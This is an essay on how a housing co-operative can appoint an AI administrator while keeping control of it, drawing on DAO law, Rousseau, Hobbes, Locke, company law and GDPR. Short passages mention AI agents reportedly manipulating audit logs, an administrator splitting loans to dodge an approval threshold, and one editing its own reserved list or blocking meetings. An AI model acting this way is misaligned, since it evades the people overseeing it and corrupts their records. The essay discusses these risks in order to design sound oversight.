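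A poll with one day's notice and a doubtful turnout is poor evidence that Ethereum's users consented to the fork. A better defence of the fork is that dissenters lost little by it, since they could keep using the old blockchain, where they still had their coins. Members of the co-operative have no such option if they quarrel over who gets the ground-floor flat, because the estate cannot be copied.

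### Wyoming's answer

The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement* (2021) sets out which prevails when a DAO's documents and code disagree. The DAO's smart contracts prevail over its articles of organisation, the founding document it files with the state, and the articles prevail over its operating agreement. The exceptions are narrow. For instance, the code cannot override the required statement that the company is a DAO or the warning that its members may have fewer rights than usual. In *Wyoming Takes the Lead With Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Kane and de Sierra-Pambley (2021) concluded that the smart contract is the primary document governing members' rights.

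The conflict rule alone would favour the attacker. But the act also holds members to a duty of good faith and fair dealing, which someone who empties the fund through a bug would presumably breach. And because an algorithmically managed DAO could form only if people could update its code, members accept the current code only until someone changes it. The founders of Ethereum Classic would have strongly objected to this, since for them the point of reading the code was that it would not change.

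The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 16, Senate* (2022) amended the act a year later. It replaced the 2021 condition on forming a DAO with a broader rule that people must be able to update every smart contract a DAO uses. The summary in the Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Decentralized autonomous organizations-amendments* makes fairly clear that the rule changed because DAOs no longer had to be either member-managed or algorithmically managed, but could be a mixture. The amendments kept the conflict rule and the duty to amend the articles whenever the smart contracts change. They also allowed a DAO to be dissolved on the ground that no natural person controls it any longer.

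LexDAO (2022), in a submission to the legislators, suggested a checkbox for founders to state how much authority code would have in their DAO. The options ran from a highly algorithmic DAO, where people intervene only in emergencies, to one where a traditional written agreement controls and the code helps with tasks such as voting. People joining a DAO could then have seen what kind of consent they were giving, but the act has no such checkbox.

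Neither act specifies who must be able to update the code, so a DAO seems to comply even if only its founder can do so. If the articles promise members a vote on every update but the code lets the founder make updates alone, the code prevails over the articles. The members' vote might then be worthless, at least until a court considered the duty of good faith.

Some DAOs have returned to written agreements. Nexus Mutual's *DAO Member Agreement* (2022) is a contract under the law of the British Virgin Islands that binds everyone who receives a membership token. Members can read the terms, but receiving a token is weak evidence that they have done so.

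### When the supplier replaces the model

People can inspect an edit to a blockchain program. Members of the co-operative can learn much less about a change to their administrator, because the supplier can replace its model without amending the co-operative's constitution, and nobody can read the new model's billions of numerical settings as rules.

*An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft for the Delaware General Assembly on AI-managed companies, requires a company's operating agreement to summarise the "structure, abilities, and training" of its AI agent (section 81-205(c)). The company's sole member may change any of these without amending the agreement, unless the change would make the summary incorrect.

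Suppose the co-operative adopts the same rule, and its supplier replaces the model overnight. Before the change, the administrator would have offered the ground-floor flat to a disabled couple, but now it offers the flat to a family of five. A summary that describes "a large language model, trained on public text and the co-operative's records, that can allocate flats and order repairs" is still accurate and needs no amendment, whereas one that gives the model's version and its error rate in tests is out of date. Whoever writes the summary therefore decides how often the agreement needs amending, and has a good reason to keep the summary vague.

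Even a detailed summary might leave out what matters most to the couple. Two models can have identical summaries of their structure, abilities and training and still weigh disability against family size differently. Members need to know how the administrator decides, but the draft doesn't require the agreement to include this.

The provision makes more sense for the single-member companies that the draft would create, because the member can amend the agreement at any time and will probably know what she has changed. With 400 members, the rule would also have to set out who may change the model and who must be told. It would need to cover changes made by the supplier too, since the draft only permits changes made by the member. The draft allows a Delaware corporation to be the sole member, so a co-operative organised as one could perhaps own an AI-managed company that ran the estate. The co-operative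 would then choose the model, and the households would have only as much say as the co-operative's rules gave them.

Whether Tuesday's allocation binds the couple depends on what the members consented to. Consent to the code as it runs doesn't settle the question. If members agreed to the old model, they have not agreed to the new one, and if they agreed to whatever the supplier installs, they have accepted every future change in advance. Consent to the purpose doesn't settle it either, because housing the family or the couple would serve the purpose equally well. Consent to a system under stated limits works better. If the motion that appointed the administrator named the model, the new one has no authority until someone with the power to approve it has done so. However, this would also block an overnight update that stops the administrator from leaking tenants' bank details.

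### Three ways to renew consent

Under **fresh consent to material changes**, the members vote again whenever a change is important enough. "Important enough" is hard to define, but the best definition is probably based on results. The co-operative could run the new model on last year's 200 most contested decisions and call a vote if more than ten came out differently. It should first run the old model twice on the same cases, since these systems don't always give the same answer. It should also count allocations separately from repairs, because changing which family gets a flat matters more than changing which plumber does a repair.

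This remedy lets members vote on the changes that matter, but it is slow. A rushed vote may look like carbonvote, and 400 households will not study test results five times a year. Small updates could also add up to a large change without any of them reaching the threshold. And a vote against the new model achieves little if the supplier has already withdrawn the old one.

Members can give consent that expires, so that the administrator's appointment ends every 31 March unless they renew it. They can then compare this year's decisions with last year's, which helps them notice a gradual change. But a model introduced in April could still allocate flats for eleven months before the members vote. The appointment also only really expires if a fallback, such as a committee, takes over on 1 April, rather than the administrator carrying on until the members vote.

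Under **consent to a procedure**, the members vote once on how the co-operative will approve changes. For example, the supplier might have to give 21 days' notice and send its test results to an elected panel, which could refuse the update. Urgent security fixes could go in at once, and the panel could reverse them within a week. Locke's case for majority rule supports this approach. It is also the only one of these remedies that deals well with the leaking bank details.

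Members risk agreeing to a procedure that places no real limits on changes. Wyoming's rule comes close to this, because it requires that people be able to update the code but does not say who must approve the updates. The members, not the panel, should therefore decide whether to widen the administrator's remit or change the panel's own rules.

The remedies work better together than alone, but a co-operative that could have only one should choose the procedure. Without it, nobody is responsible for deciding whether a change is material, and members end up arguing about that during a crisis, as Ethereum's users did in 2016.

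Even with a procedure in place, the panel may not learn of Tuesday's change until Friday, and by then the family of five could have moved in. Turning them out would seriously harm people who did nothing wrong, so the co-operative might have to let the allocation stand and offer the couple the next suitable flat. The DAO's members recovered their ether largely because the attacker had to wait before withdrawing it. The co-operative could add a similar delay by making every allocation provisional for 14 days, which would give the panel time to reverse it before anyone moves.

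## How members can delegate administration without giving up authority

Even when a co-operative has a good procedure for approving software updates, its AI administrator still makes almost every ordinary decision. The best defence of this arrangement is that people who hold authority have never had to do the administration themselves. A town's voters, for example, keep their authority when they employ a clerk. If the members can change the administrator's instructions, dismiss it and take the work back, it is hard to see what authority they lose by letting it make routine decisions such as which plumber to hire.

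### Rousseau on sovereign and government

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau compared a political community to a person walking, who must want to go somewhere and have legs that can carry her there. Making laws corresponds to the wanting and belongs to the citizens as a body, whom Rousseau called the sovereign. Carrying out the laws in particular cases corresponds to the work of the legs and belongs to the government. In the co-operative, a rule that disabled applicants come first for ground-floor flats is a law, while giving flat 12 to a particular couple is an act of government.

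Rousseau argued that the people have no contract with their government. Its officials hold a commission, which the people, as sovereign, can limit, change or take back whenever they like. By this reasoning, the co-operative's contract with its supplier can entitle the supplier to money, which a court may make the co-operative pay, but not to go on running the estate.

He also thought it better for the people not to administer. They cannot stay assembled all day, and those who make the laws should keep their minds on general questions, because private interests corrupt them once they start deciding particular cases. This is a point in favour of an AI administrator. If 400 households voted on every allocation, many would vote for their friends, whereas software has no friends or relatives on the waiting list. It may have other biases, though, and these can be harder to spot than favouritism.

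Rousseau argued that the people could not hand over lawmaking. He said the English were free only while they were electing members of parliament, and slaves as soon as the election was over. On this view, members may leave allocations to the administrator but must themselves vote on the allocation rules.

They must also keep meeting. Rousseau wanted assemblies on fixed dates, which nobody has to call and nobody can cancel, because he expected every government to try to prevent them. His example was the decemvirs, ten Roman officials elected for a year and kept on for a second, who tried to stay in power by forbidding the assemblies to meet. In the chapter *How to Check the Usurpations of Government*, he proposed that every periodic assembly open with two questions, which nobody may suppress and on which the people vote separately:

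1. Do they wish to keep the present form of government?
2. Do they wish to leave the administration to those now in charge of it?

For the co-operative, the form of government is having an AI administrator instead of, say, an elected committee. Those now in charge are the current system and its supplier. A member who likes software allocating flats but distrusts the supplier would vote yes to the form of government and no to those in charge. If the only question on the ballot were "Shall we keep the administrator?", she could not express this view, and the supplier could present a vote for automation as a vote for its product.

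Rousseau gave no exact rule for how often the sovereign should meet, but he thought it should meet more often the stronger the government is. He also considered government by one person the most vigorous kind, and the one in which a private will most easily takes over. An organisation run by a single AI system that makes hundreds of decisions a day therefore seems to need more frequent meetings than one run by a committee of volunteers.

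### Hobbes's sleeping king

Thomas Hobbes is a less likely ally, since he preferred monarchy. But Hobbes, in *De Cive* (1642), explained very clearly how a people can stop governing for a while without losing power. He compared the time between its meetings to a king's sleep. A sleeping king gives no commands, but he is still king. Suppose, then, that a people elects a ruler for life and goes home. What it has given away depends on its right to meet again:

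- If it has fixed no future meeting, it no longer exists as a body, and the ruler may choose his own successor. This is like a king with no heir who leaves someone in charge and dies in the night.
- If it has fixed a meeting for after the ruler's death, it still owns the power and he merely has the use of it. The king wakes in the morning and takes his kingdom back.
- If it has fixed meetings during the ruler's term, he is only its chief officer, and it can dismiss him early. The king is awake and can recall his deputy at any time.
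- If it can meet only when the ruler allows, it has lost everything at once. The king cannot wake until his deputy agrees.

A co-operative could easily end up in the last position by accident. If the administrator keeps the members' addresses, books the hall and sends out the notices, members may be unable to meet without its help. Hobbes thought that even the ruler's promise to call meetings would be worthless, because no body would exist to hold him to it. Members of a co-operative are better placed because they can ask a court to order a meeting, but a court case takes months, and the administrator would run the estate in the meantime.

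The historian Richard Tuck, in *The Sleeping Sovereign*, traces how this idea became the basis of modern constitutions. He starts before Hobbes, with the sixteenth-century French jurist Jean Bodin, who first separated sovereignty from government. Tuck argues that for Rousseau the distinction made democracy possible again in large commercial states, where citizens could not spend their days in public assemblies. The French economist Turgot told Hume in 1767 that *The Social Contract* was in essence a precise distinction between sovereignty and government.

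The practical result was the constitutional referendum. The people vote on the fundamental rules and then leave a government to make ordinary law within them. According to The New Rambler Review's *The People Reconsidered*, Tuck's history turns from theory to practice in May 1778, when Massachusetts put a constitution to a statewide vote. The voters rejected that draft and approved a different one two years later.

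This arrangement is looser than the one Rousseau's remarks about the English suggest, because it lets the government make ordinary laws as well as carry them out. It is also more practical, because members of the co-operative could vote on its charter and main allocation rules and leave the laundry rota to the administrator.

### Locke's limit on passing power along

Section 141 of Locke's *Second Treatise* seems to count against such delegation. Locke argued that a legislature cannot transfer its power to make laws, because the people granted it that power "only to make Laws, and not to make Legislators". He held that only the people can replace the lawmakers whose rules they have agreed to follow.

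Locke thought that only the people may choose who makes their laws. Here the people are the members, so his argument does not stop them from appointing an AI administrator. But suppose they elect a board of seven to write the house rules, and the board signs a contract that leaves the writing to an AI system. Locke's argument rules this out. The members agreed to accept rules made by those seven people, perhaps because they trusted their judgement, and nobody asked them about the AI system. The board can still buy a program that orders boiler parts, since Locke was concerned with making laws.

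Likewise, if the members appoint one system and it hands allocations to another firm's system to save time, the members have not authorised the second system. They could avoid this problem by letting the board or the administrator appoint others under the charter. The eighteenth-century jurist Thomas Rutherforth interpreted Locke as allowing this, reasoning that people who can grant a power can also grant a right to pass it on.

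Scholars disagree about whether Locke objected even to a grant that the legislature could take back. The underlying question in their dispute is whether the US Congress may let executive agencies make rules. Mortenson and Bagley (2021), in *Delegation at the Founding*, argue that by "transfer" Locke meant giving something away for good, as in the sale of land. He was arguing against the absolutists' claim that the people had given their power to the king outright, as Bodin thought a people could. On this reading, a legislature may let others exercise its power as long as it supervises them and can take the power back.

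Wurman, in *Nondelegation at the Founding* (2021), replies that Locke did not use "transfer" so consistently. In section 135 Locke also used it for the people's original grant to the legislature, which Mortenson and Bagley themselves regard as a delegation. More importantly, Wurman argues that giving power to someone who can block its return is in effect giving it away. His example is from 1803, when Congress considered letting President Jefferson make all the laws for the Louisiana Territory. Representative John Randolph objected that Congress might never recover the power, because the president could veto any attempt and would need only a small minority in either house to uphold the veto.

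Mortenson and Bagley explain better what Locke was arguing against, though his wording is looser than they suggest. The co-operative doesn't have to choose between the two readings, because both treat a grant of power that nobody can recall as a surrender. Wurman's point matters more for software, because a charter may let members dismiss the administrator by a simple vote, but that right is of little use if only the administrator can open the doors and pay the wages the next morning.

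### Delegation and abdication in company law

Company directors face a similar question, since the law makes them responsible for the business and they leave most of it to managers. A leading American case is *Grimes v. Donald*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1996. James Donald, the chief executive of DSC Communications, had a contract that put him in charge of general management and let him leave with a large payment if he judged in good faith that the board was interfering unreasonably. A shareholder argued that the board had abdicated its authority because it could no longer afford to supervise him.

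The court accepted that directors may not give up the core duties of managing a company, but found that this board had not done so. The board could still overrule Donald, and at worst it would have to pay for doing so. The court pointed out that every business decision limits later ones. For example, a company that has decided to make bricks is less free to make bottles.

This rule is sensible for investors, who can usually sell their shares if they dislike the bargain, but too lenient for people who live under the decisions. If dismissing the administrator would cost the co-operative three years' fees and the money for a new roof, members may keep it only because they cannot afford to dismiss it. The cost of recall therefore has to be one the members could afford.

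English law puts more weight on supervision. In *Re Barings plc (No 5)* (1999), the High Court disqualified three former directors after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, lost £827 million and brought down their bank. The judge held that directors may delegate tasks and, to a reasonable extent, trust the people who do them, but must still supervise the work and know enough about the business to do so. Leeson had reported large profits from trading that was supposed to carry very little risk. His superiors received reports but did not understand the trading well enough to see that the figures were implausible.

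### A test for surrender

James Wilson, who helped draft the US Constitution, taught in 1791 that the people may delegate lawmaking "for a certain period, on certain conditions, under certain limitations". Mortenson and Bagley quote him to show how ordinary delegation seemed at the time. His conditions, together with the arguments above, suggest five questions to ask about any AI administrator:

1. Does it have a defined scope? The members should keep whatever they have not handed over. The Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, let a committee act for Congress during its recess but withheld every power that needed the votes of nine states. No list will be perfectly clear. Chief Justice John Marshall admitted in 1825 that nobody had exactly drawn the line between important subjects and details that others may fill in. The administrator should therefore report any gap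 in the rules that it has had to fill, so that members can vote on a rule for next time.
2. Can the members revoke its powers in practice? They need to be able to meet without its help, afford the cost of ending the contract, and have someone ready to take over the bank account, the records and the locks.
3. Do its reports make sense to the members? They should be able to learn in half an hour who got flats, who was passed over, what the repairs cost and which complaints succeeded. Someone other than the administrator should check a sample, since Leeson also ran the office that recorded his trades.
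4. Does a human answer for the appointment? Rousseau's officials did their duty as citizens, and the people could blame them for failing in it, but blaming software achieves nothing. A named person should therefore be responsible for recommending the system, watching it and suspending it if necessary. Without the power to suspend it, she would only be someone to blame.
5. Does the appointment end unless the members renew it? The date should be fixed in advance, with Rousseau's two questions on the ballot.

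The second question is the most important, because members who can recall the administrator can also correct a vague remit or demand better reports. Without that power, even excellent reports won't help them. The other questions still matter, because members who don't understand what the administrator is doing cannot tell when to recall it.

Two possible charters for the co-operative show how the test works. Both contain the sentence "Ultimate authority remains with the members."

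| | Charter A | Charter B |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Sets the maintenance budget below a ceiling chosen by members, orders repairs, allocates flats by the members' published priorities and enforces the house rules | Does whatever good management requires, including rewriting the house rules |
| Recall | A majority can dismiss it, and any 20 households can call a meeting. A committee holds spare keys, passwords and a weekly copy of the records. Ending the contract costs one month's fee | A majority can dismiss it, but only the administrator can call a meeting. The supplier holds the records and door codes. Ending the contract costs three years' fees |
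| Reports | Two pages every quarter, with a sample of decisions checked by an outside auditor | A complete log of about 40,000 entries a month |
| Responsible human | An elected secretary, who can suspend it | Nobody: the board and the supplier both disclaim responsibility |
| Renewal | Two votes on the first Saturday of every March | Automatic, unless a meeting decides otherwise |

Charter A passes the test and Charter B fails it, although both let a majority dismiss the administrator and Charter B provides for far more disclosure. Under Charter B, the members are like Hobbes's king who cannot wake without his deputy's consent. The test concerns who holds authority, not how well anyone uses it, so the estate might still run very well under Charter B, perhaps better than under Charter A.

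Some charters will fall in between. Having no responsible secretary would be a serious fault in Charter A, but the members would still hold authority because they could elect one at their next meeting. They would have no reliable way to correct any fault if the charter let only the administrator call meetings.

Suppose 390 households vote for Charter B and ten vote against it. Hobbes would say the ten must obey, because a people can validly give away all its power and each person has agreed to accept what the majority decides. Rousseau thought giving away sovereignty contradicts the purpose of forming a community, and so could bind nobody. Rousseau has the better argument in the case of the co-operative. The ten agreed to accept the decisions of a majority that could change its mind and that they could hope to join. Charter B largely takes that chance away from them and from everyone who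 moves in later. They may have good reason to follow the administrator's instructions about fire doors, but the vote alone doesn't oblige them to accept everything the administrator decides from then on.

### A sovereign who never wakes

A sceptic might accept the test and still doubt that it protects anything. Suppose Charter A has been in force for nine years. About 30 of the 400 households attend each March, and both questions pass in ten minutes. The members have every right that the test requires, but the administrator seems to be in charge.

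Hobbes's comparison gives a partial answer, because he counted a king as asleep rather than dead if the king could wake, however long he slept. People often keep powers they hardly use. A landlord who hasn't visited a house for nine years still owns it, and members who are content with their administrator have little reason to take the time to say so.

Rousseau was much less relaxed about indifference, and thought that a state was as good as lost once its citizens said of public affairs, "What does it matter to me?" He also warned that a government can prevent people from speaking and then treat their silence as support. That warning would apply to Charter B from the first day, but not to Charter A, where any 20 households can call a meeting.

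The sceptic is right that members can lose the ability to wake. After nine years the committee may have spare keys but no member who knows how to run the heating, and the 30 who attend may not be able to find replacements. By then the members have authority in name only, whatever made people stop attending. This is a reason to test the ability directly, as low attendance is only a rough sign that it has gone.

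The charter could guard against this by requiring at least 100 households to vote in March and, if fewer do, reducing the administrator to a caretaker that handles safety and urgent repairs until enough of them meet. Flats would stand empty in the meantime, which is unfair to the families on the waiting list, so a second meeting should follow within a few weeks. Under this rule, members would have to vote to get the full service back, whereas automatic renewal lets them keep it without voting.

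The charter could also require the co-operative to switch the administrator off for one weekend a year. During that weekend, the committee would run the estate with its own keys, passwords and copy of the records. If the committee could not get a broken boiler repaired by Sunday evening, the members would know that they were not yet able to dismiss the administrator.

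## Which decisions are reserved to humans, and how a reserved list works

The power to dismiss an AI administrator comes too late for some decisions. If an administrator evicts a family in June, the members can vote it out the following March, but by then the family will have lived somewhere else for nine months. For such cases, a charter can list reserved decisions, which the administrator may prepare but only humans may take. Writing the list is fairly easy, but getting the right cases to the right people is harder because the administrator handles most of the paperwork before they see it.

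### From proposal to record

Suppose a household is seven months behind with its rent, and the administrator concludes that the co-operative should evict it. The charter reserves evictions to an elected panel of five members. The case has to go through six steps: classification, notice, a human decision, verification, execution and a record.

Classification means recognising that a proposed action is on the list. This is easy when the administrator opens a file called "eviction", but some evictions are filed as something else. The hospital patient whose flat looked empty because she wasn't using her key would have lost her home through an action the administrator recorded as an ordinary allocation. The list should therefore describe actions by their effects, not their labels, such as "anything that ends a person's use of their home".

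The panel then needs notice of the case. Similarly, a UK company that calls a general meeting must give shareholders information about the issues they will vote on, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2025* (2025). For an eviction, the panel needs the rent record, the household's explanation and the alternatives that the administrator rejected, such as a repayment plan. Even without lying, the administrator could give inadequate notice by sending 300 pages the night before, or by leaving out that a delayed benefit payment caused the arrears. The household should get the same papers and be able to send the panel its own.

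In the third step, the panel hears the household and votes. It must be free to choose something the administrator did not propose, because a panel that can only say yes or no to an eviction may never consider a repayment plan. This step fails if too few members turn up or if members sign whatever they receive.

Verification means checking that the approval is genuine, comes from people entitled to give it, and covers this action against this household. A genuine approval to evict the household in flat 31 does not authorise an eviction from flat 13, even if someone attaches it to flat 13's file.

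A decision can be carried out wrongly even after a genuine approval. The household may pay its arrears the morning after the vote, or the administrator may go beyond what the panel approved and remove the household from the waiting list for other flats. An approval should therefore state its conditions and expire after, say, 60 days.

The record shows what the panel saw, how it voted and what the administrator did next. Without it, the household has little to base an appeal on, and the members can't tell whether the panel is doing its job. Fasken asks how anyone can verify an agent's compliance if the agent can influence the evidence, and mentions recent incidents in which AI agents manipulated records and audit logs. The panel's secretary should therefore keep a copy that the administrator cannot alter.

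The charter also has to settle what happens if the administrator skips the procedure. In public law, a decision is void if the proper authority has improperly handed it to a machine, according to Just Security's *Process Rights and the Automation of Public Services through AI*. That is the right rule for evictions, since the family should be able to go home. But it would be unfair to a roofer who did the work in good faith and wants to be paid. The UK's *Companies Act 2006* is more flexible about certain dealings between a company and its directors. If the directors skip a required vote, the company can usually undo the deal unless the members later affirm it. The co-operative could treat unapproved decisions against individuals as void, and let members affirm or undo unapproved contracts.

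### Four existing lists

Lawmakers and courts have long used lists of reserved decisions to control company directors, government contractors and officials. Most of these lists have nothing to do with AI, but they address the same problem of how to let someone else do the work without losing control of it.

UK company law lets directors run the business but reserves certain decisions for the shareholders. Inform Direct, which sells software for company records, lists several that need a special majority, including amending the articles of association (the company's constitution), reducing its share capital and winding it up voluntarily. Shareholders can also remove directors and auditors, and LegalVision, a law firm, explains that a company may not require more than an ordinary majority for this. The Companies Act also requires members' approval for some deals in which directors have a personal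 interest, such as certain payments to a director for losing office.

Many companies add to the statutory list. Sprintlaw's *When Is A Special Resolution Required In The UK?* mentions major borrowing, significant acquisitions and deals with related parties. It warns that such lists often appear in both the articles and a separate shareholders' agreement, and that if the two don't match, a decision may be valid under one and disputed under the other. The co-operative should keep a single list, since an administrator with two could follow whichever allows it to do more.

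In the United States, the Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998, or FAIR Act, defines "inherently governmental functions", which federal employees must perform. These functions include decisions that bind the country, significantly affect a private person's life, liberty or property, or control federal employees. Contractors may still gather information, give advice and do routine work. A 2011 policy letter from the Office of Federal Procurement Policy added that contractors may develop options or make choices within limits set by officials, but officials must decide the overall course and be able to override the contractor. The letter also told agencies to keep enough capable staff to stay in control of the work. The co-operative would practise running the estate by hand for the same reason.

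Since the 1970s, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has held that parliament must settle essential matters itself, above all those that affect basic rights, and may not leave them to the executive. In the 1978 Kalkar case, about a fast-breeder nuclear reactor, the court treated the decision whether to use this technology as parliament's. But it accepted that parliament could require precautions in line with the current state of science and technology, and let the authorities work out what that meant. The doctrine therefore mainly reserves the making of rules. In the co-operative, it would reserve the setting of allocation priorities to the members and let the administrator apply them. It is less useful for the eviction, which applies an existing rule but could still take away someone's home.

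Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, is the only one of the four written specifically for automated decisions. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on her explicit consent. If a firm relies on the contract or consent exception, she can still ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

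Article 22 has some advantages over a list that members write for themselves. It protects outsiders as well as members, so the family on the waiting list could rely on it. It also treats consent as individual, so a vote of the 400 households to appoint the administrator is not explicit consent from the household facing eviction or from the family waiting for a flat. But Article 22 doesn't specify which human must step in, so an employee of the administrator's supplier might be enough, whereas UK company law and the German doctrine give the decision to a particular body.

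Article 22 of the GDPR still applies, although the EU is revising the regulation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, saw this as weakening a key safeguard. By March 2026 a compromise text in the Council, where the member states negotiate, appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its position on 21 October, and the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Digital Rulebook* (2026), mentions no change to the article. The revision isn't final. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations with the European Parliament begin only once its members have agreed their own position.

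### What the lists have in common

Four criteria explain most of what is on these lists: importance, irreversibility, discretion over individual rights, and control over whoever does the administering.

Importance is a criterion in every case, from winding up a company to choosing nuclear power, but how important a decision is depends on whose point of view one takes. An eviction hardly affects the co-operative's accounts, but it may be the worst thing that happens to that family in ten years. If the list measures importance only in money, it will leave out evictions, so the co-operative should also consider the effect on whoever stands to lose most.

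None of the four lists makes irreversibility an explicit test, but it helps to explain several entries. Shareholders can replace a bad director, but a company that has wound up and paid out its assets is gone. If irreversibility were the only test, it would reserve too much, because humans would have to decide even whether the administrator could fell a dead tree. The co-operative can also make some decisions easier to reverse. Making allocations provisional for 14 days, as suggested earlier, gives humans a chance to correct them and so weakens the case for reserving them.

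The third criterion, discretion over individual rights, comes from the FAIR Act and Article 22. Deciding whether a family that has lost an income should have another six months takes a lot of discretion, while adding up its arrears takes none. According to Just Security's article, human judgement risks treating equal cases unequally, and machine judgement risks treating unequal cases equally. For allocations under published priorities, the risk from human judgement is probably worse, because neighbours may favour their friends. For evictions, the risk from machine judgement is worse, because people fall behind with rent for very different reasons.

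Control over the administrator covers its appointment and dismissal, its instructions, its model and the reserved list. It also covers deals that benefit its supplier, much as the Companies Act covers deals that benefit directors. This is the most important of the four criteria because the others depend on it. For example, an administrator that could edit the list could remove evictions from it. The criterion also covers matters that look trivial, such as the address to which the panel's notices go.

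Just Security's article raises a serious objection to reserving any decisions for humans. Once a system is much better than its human colleagues, their interventions may make the service worse. The article therefore expects today's rules against delegation to look outdated, and proposes that the law examine how a public body bought and tested its system. The objection has some force for allocations, where the members have already fixed the priorities and an auditor can count the mistakes. It has less for evictions, where members may reasonably disagree about how much patience a family deserves, so no test can show that the administrator's answer was right. It has almost none for control of the administrator, since someone else has to judge the test results.

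The co-operative should reserve a decision if it affects control of the administrator, if it is both serious and hard to reverse, or if it requires discretion about an individual's important rights. The main reason for an exception is the harm that delay could cause. For example, nobody should have to convene a panel before responding to a gas leak in a stairwell.

### Delaware's draft as a reserved list

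The draft act on AI companies for the Delaware General Assembly divides powers fairly clearly between a company's sole member and its AI manager, although it contains no list labelled as reserved. The member chooses the AI agent that acts as manager, may change the company's statement of purpose at any time, and may dissolve the company. Only the member may sue in the company's name to enforce its rights. The manager runs the rest of the business and must document every action in a signed record, which the member may read. Either may decide to pay company money to the member, as long as enough capital remains.

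Judged by the four criteria, this list does well on control and poorly on individual rights. The member chooses the manager and can shut the company down. But if the stated purpose covers it, the manager could borrow heavily, sign a 20-year lease or dismiss a worker without asking anyone. Everyone except the owner has to rely on other laws for protection.

It is also unclear whether the member could reserve more decisions. The manager must comply with the operating agreement, so a clause requiring the member's approval for loans above $50,000 seems possible. But the agreement cannot change the section that puts the manager in charge of the business. A court could treat the clause as an instruction that the manager must follow, or as a forbidden change to who manages. The legislature could settle the question by adding one sentence to the statute.

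The draft has no express clause on removing the manager either. The power to designate one presumably includes the power to replace it, and firms applying to the test scheme must swear they are technically able to terminate their agent. But a member whose company has no manager must designate a new AI agent within 30 days and run the business itself until then. After 30 continuous days without an agent, a court may dissolve the company. In terms of Rousseau's two questions, the member can dismiss the present administrator but cannot do without an AI one, except by closing the company.

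Strictly speaking, the draft doesn't reserve any decisions to humans either. It reserves them to the member, which during the test must be a legal entity, not an individual. The member may appoint a human representative, but it may also let an agent sign its official filings. The draft doesn't require that agent to be human, so a member could apparently authorise an AI system to sign the filing that changes the company's purpose. Argentina's senators left a similar gap when they discussed making a legal person responsible for an automated company. To reserve a decision to humans, a charter must explicitly require a human to make it.

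An AI company may have only one member, which is its largest difference from the co-operative. A sole member avoids the problem of collective consent because there is no meeting to call, minority to outvote or dispute about what the members wanted. Even if the co-operative owned such a company, the draft would not help the co-operative's 400 households agree on how to make decisions.

### Ten decisions in the co-operative

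The co-operative needs to separate decisions for all members from decisions for the panel, because 400 households cannot sensibly hear one family's reasons for falling behind with its rent. It could divide ten typical decisions as follows.

| Decision | Who decides | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing a lift motor for £900 | Administrator | Cheap and easy to correct |
| Shutting off the gas after a leak | Administrator, with human review within a day | Delay is more dangerous than a mistake |
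| Fining a household £30 for a blocked stairwell | Administrator, with appeal to the panel | Small and refundable |
| Allocating a vacant flat | Administrator, provisionally for 14 days | Members have set the priorities, and the panel can correct mistakes |
| Changing the allocation priorities | Members | A rule for everyone, on which members disagree |
| Evicting a household | Panel | Serious, hard to reverse and full of discretion |
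| Borrowing £2 million against the buildings | Members | Puts every home at risk for decades |
| Installing a camera that overlooks the neighbour's garden | Panel, but only if the neighbour agrees | Affects someone who has no vote |
| Replacing the administrator's model | Panel, except for urgent security fixes | Control over the administrator |
| Changing the reserved list | Members | Control over every other entry |

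The allocation is the hardest decision to place. It matters a great deal to the families, and it probably counts as a decision with significant effects under Article 22. A co-operative in the EU would have to fit it into one of the exceptions, and the family that lost out could often ask a human to review it. The administrator can decide alone when the published priorities give a clear answer. If they leave a real choice between a family of five and a disabled couple, the case needs discretion, and the administrator should send it to the panel.

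Reserving the decision about the camera to a human panel gives the neighbour a hearing, but the panel has no more right than the administrator to watch her garden. If she refuses, the co-operative should point the camera somewhere else.

### An administrator that classifies its own cases

The table is useful only if someone applies it correctly, and the administrator will usually be the first to apply it. Fasken describes Delaware's scheme as requiring an AI agent to check each planned activity against coded limits before acting, although the June 2026 draft contains no such requirement. Such a check would work well for a spending cap but badly for the hospital patient's flat, because an administrator that wrongly believed the flat was empty would probably repeat the mistake when checking itself.

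An auditor can check a random sample of the decisions that the administrator treated as ordinary. This is a good way to detect frequent mistakes, but a poor way to prevent a single disaster. Suppose the administrator treats 30,000 decisions as ordinary in a quarter, and 1% of them should have been reserved to humans. An auditor who reads 60 has about a 45% chance of finding at least one of the mistakes, and one who reads 300 has about a 95% chance. But if the only mistake is a single hidden eviction, an auditor who reads 300 has only a 1% chance of finding it.

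For the most serious decisions, the co-operative needs a barrier that doesn't depend on the administrator's classification, since even an honest administrator can misunderstand a case. Its bank can refuse to lend without the members' approval. The door system can block the cancellation of a resident's key unless the panel has authorised it.

Members should also be able to claim that a matter is reserved. Except in an emergency, the claim should pause the matter until the panel rules. Some members will use this to delay matters such as a neighbour's new kitchen, so the panel has to be able to dismiss weak claims within a day or two.

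When in doubt, the administrator should refer the case. However, a panel that meets for two hours a month and spends 20 minutes on each case can hear only six. If the administrator refers 50, the panel will either fall behind or stop reading them. A reserved list is therefore safer if it is short enough for the panel to handle every case properly.

### Large decisions in small pieces

Suppose the charter reserves decisions on loans above £50,000 to humans. The administrator could take out 41 loans of £49,000 and borrow just over £2 million without asking anyone. It might split transactions like this without trying to evade the rule. If small orders go through in a day and large ones take six weeks, an administrator told to finish repairs quickly has a reason to place small orders.

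Existing law often deals with splitting by counting related transactions together. When a UK company buys property from a director in a series of deals, their combined value determines whether members must approve. EU procurement rules also forbid public bodies to subdivide a contract to escape the rules, unless they have objective reasons. But someone still has to judge which transactions are related, which brings back the problem of classification.

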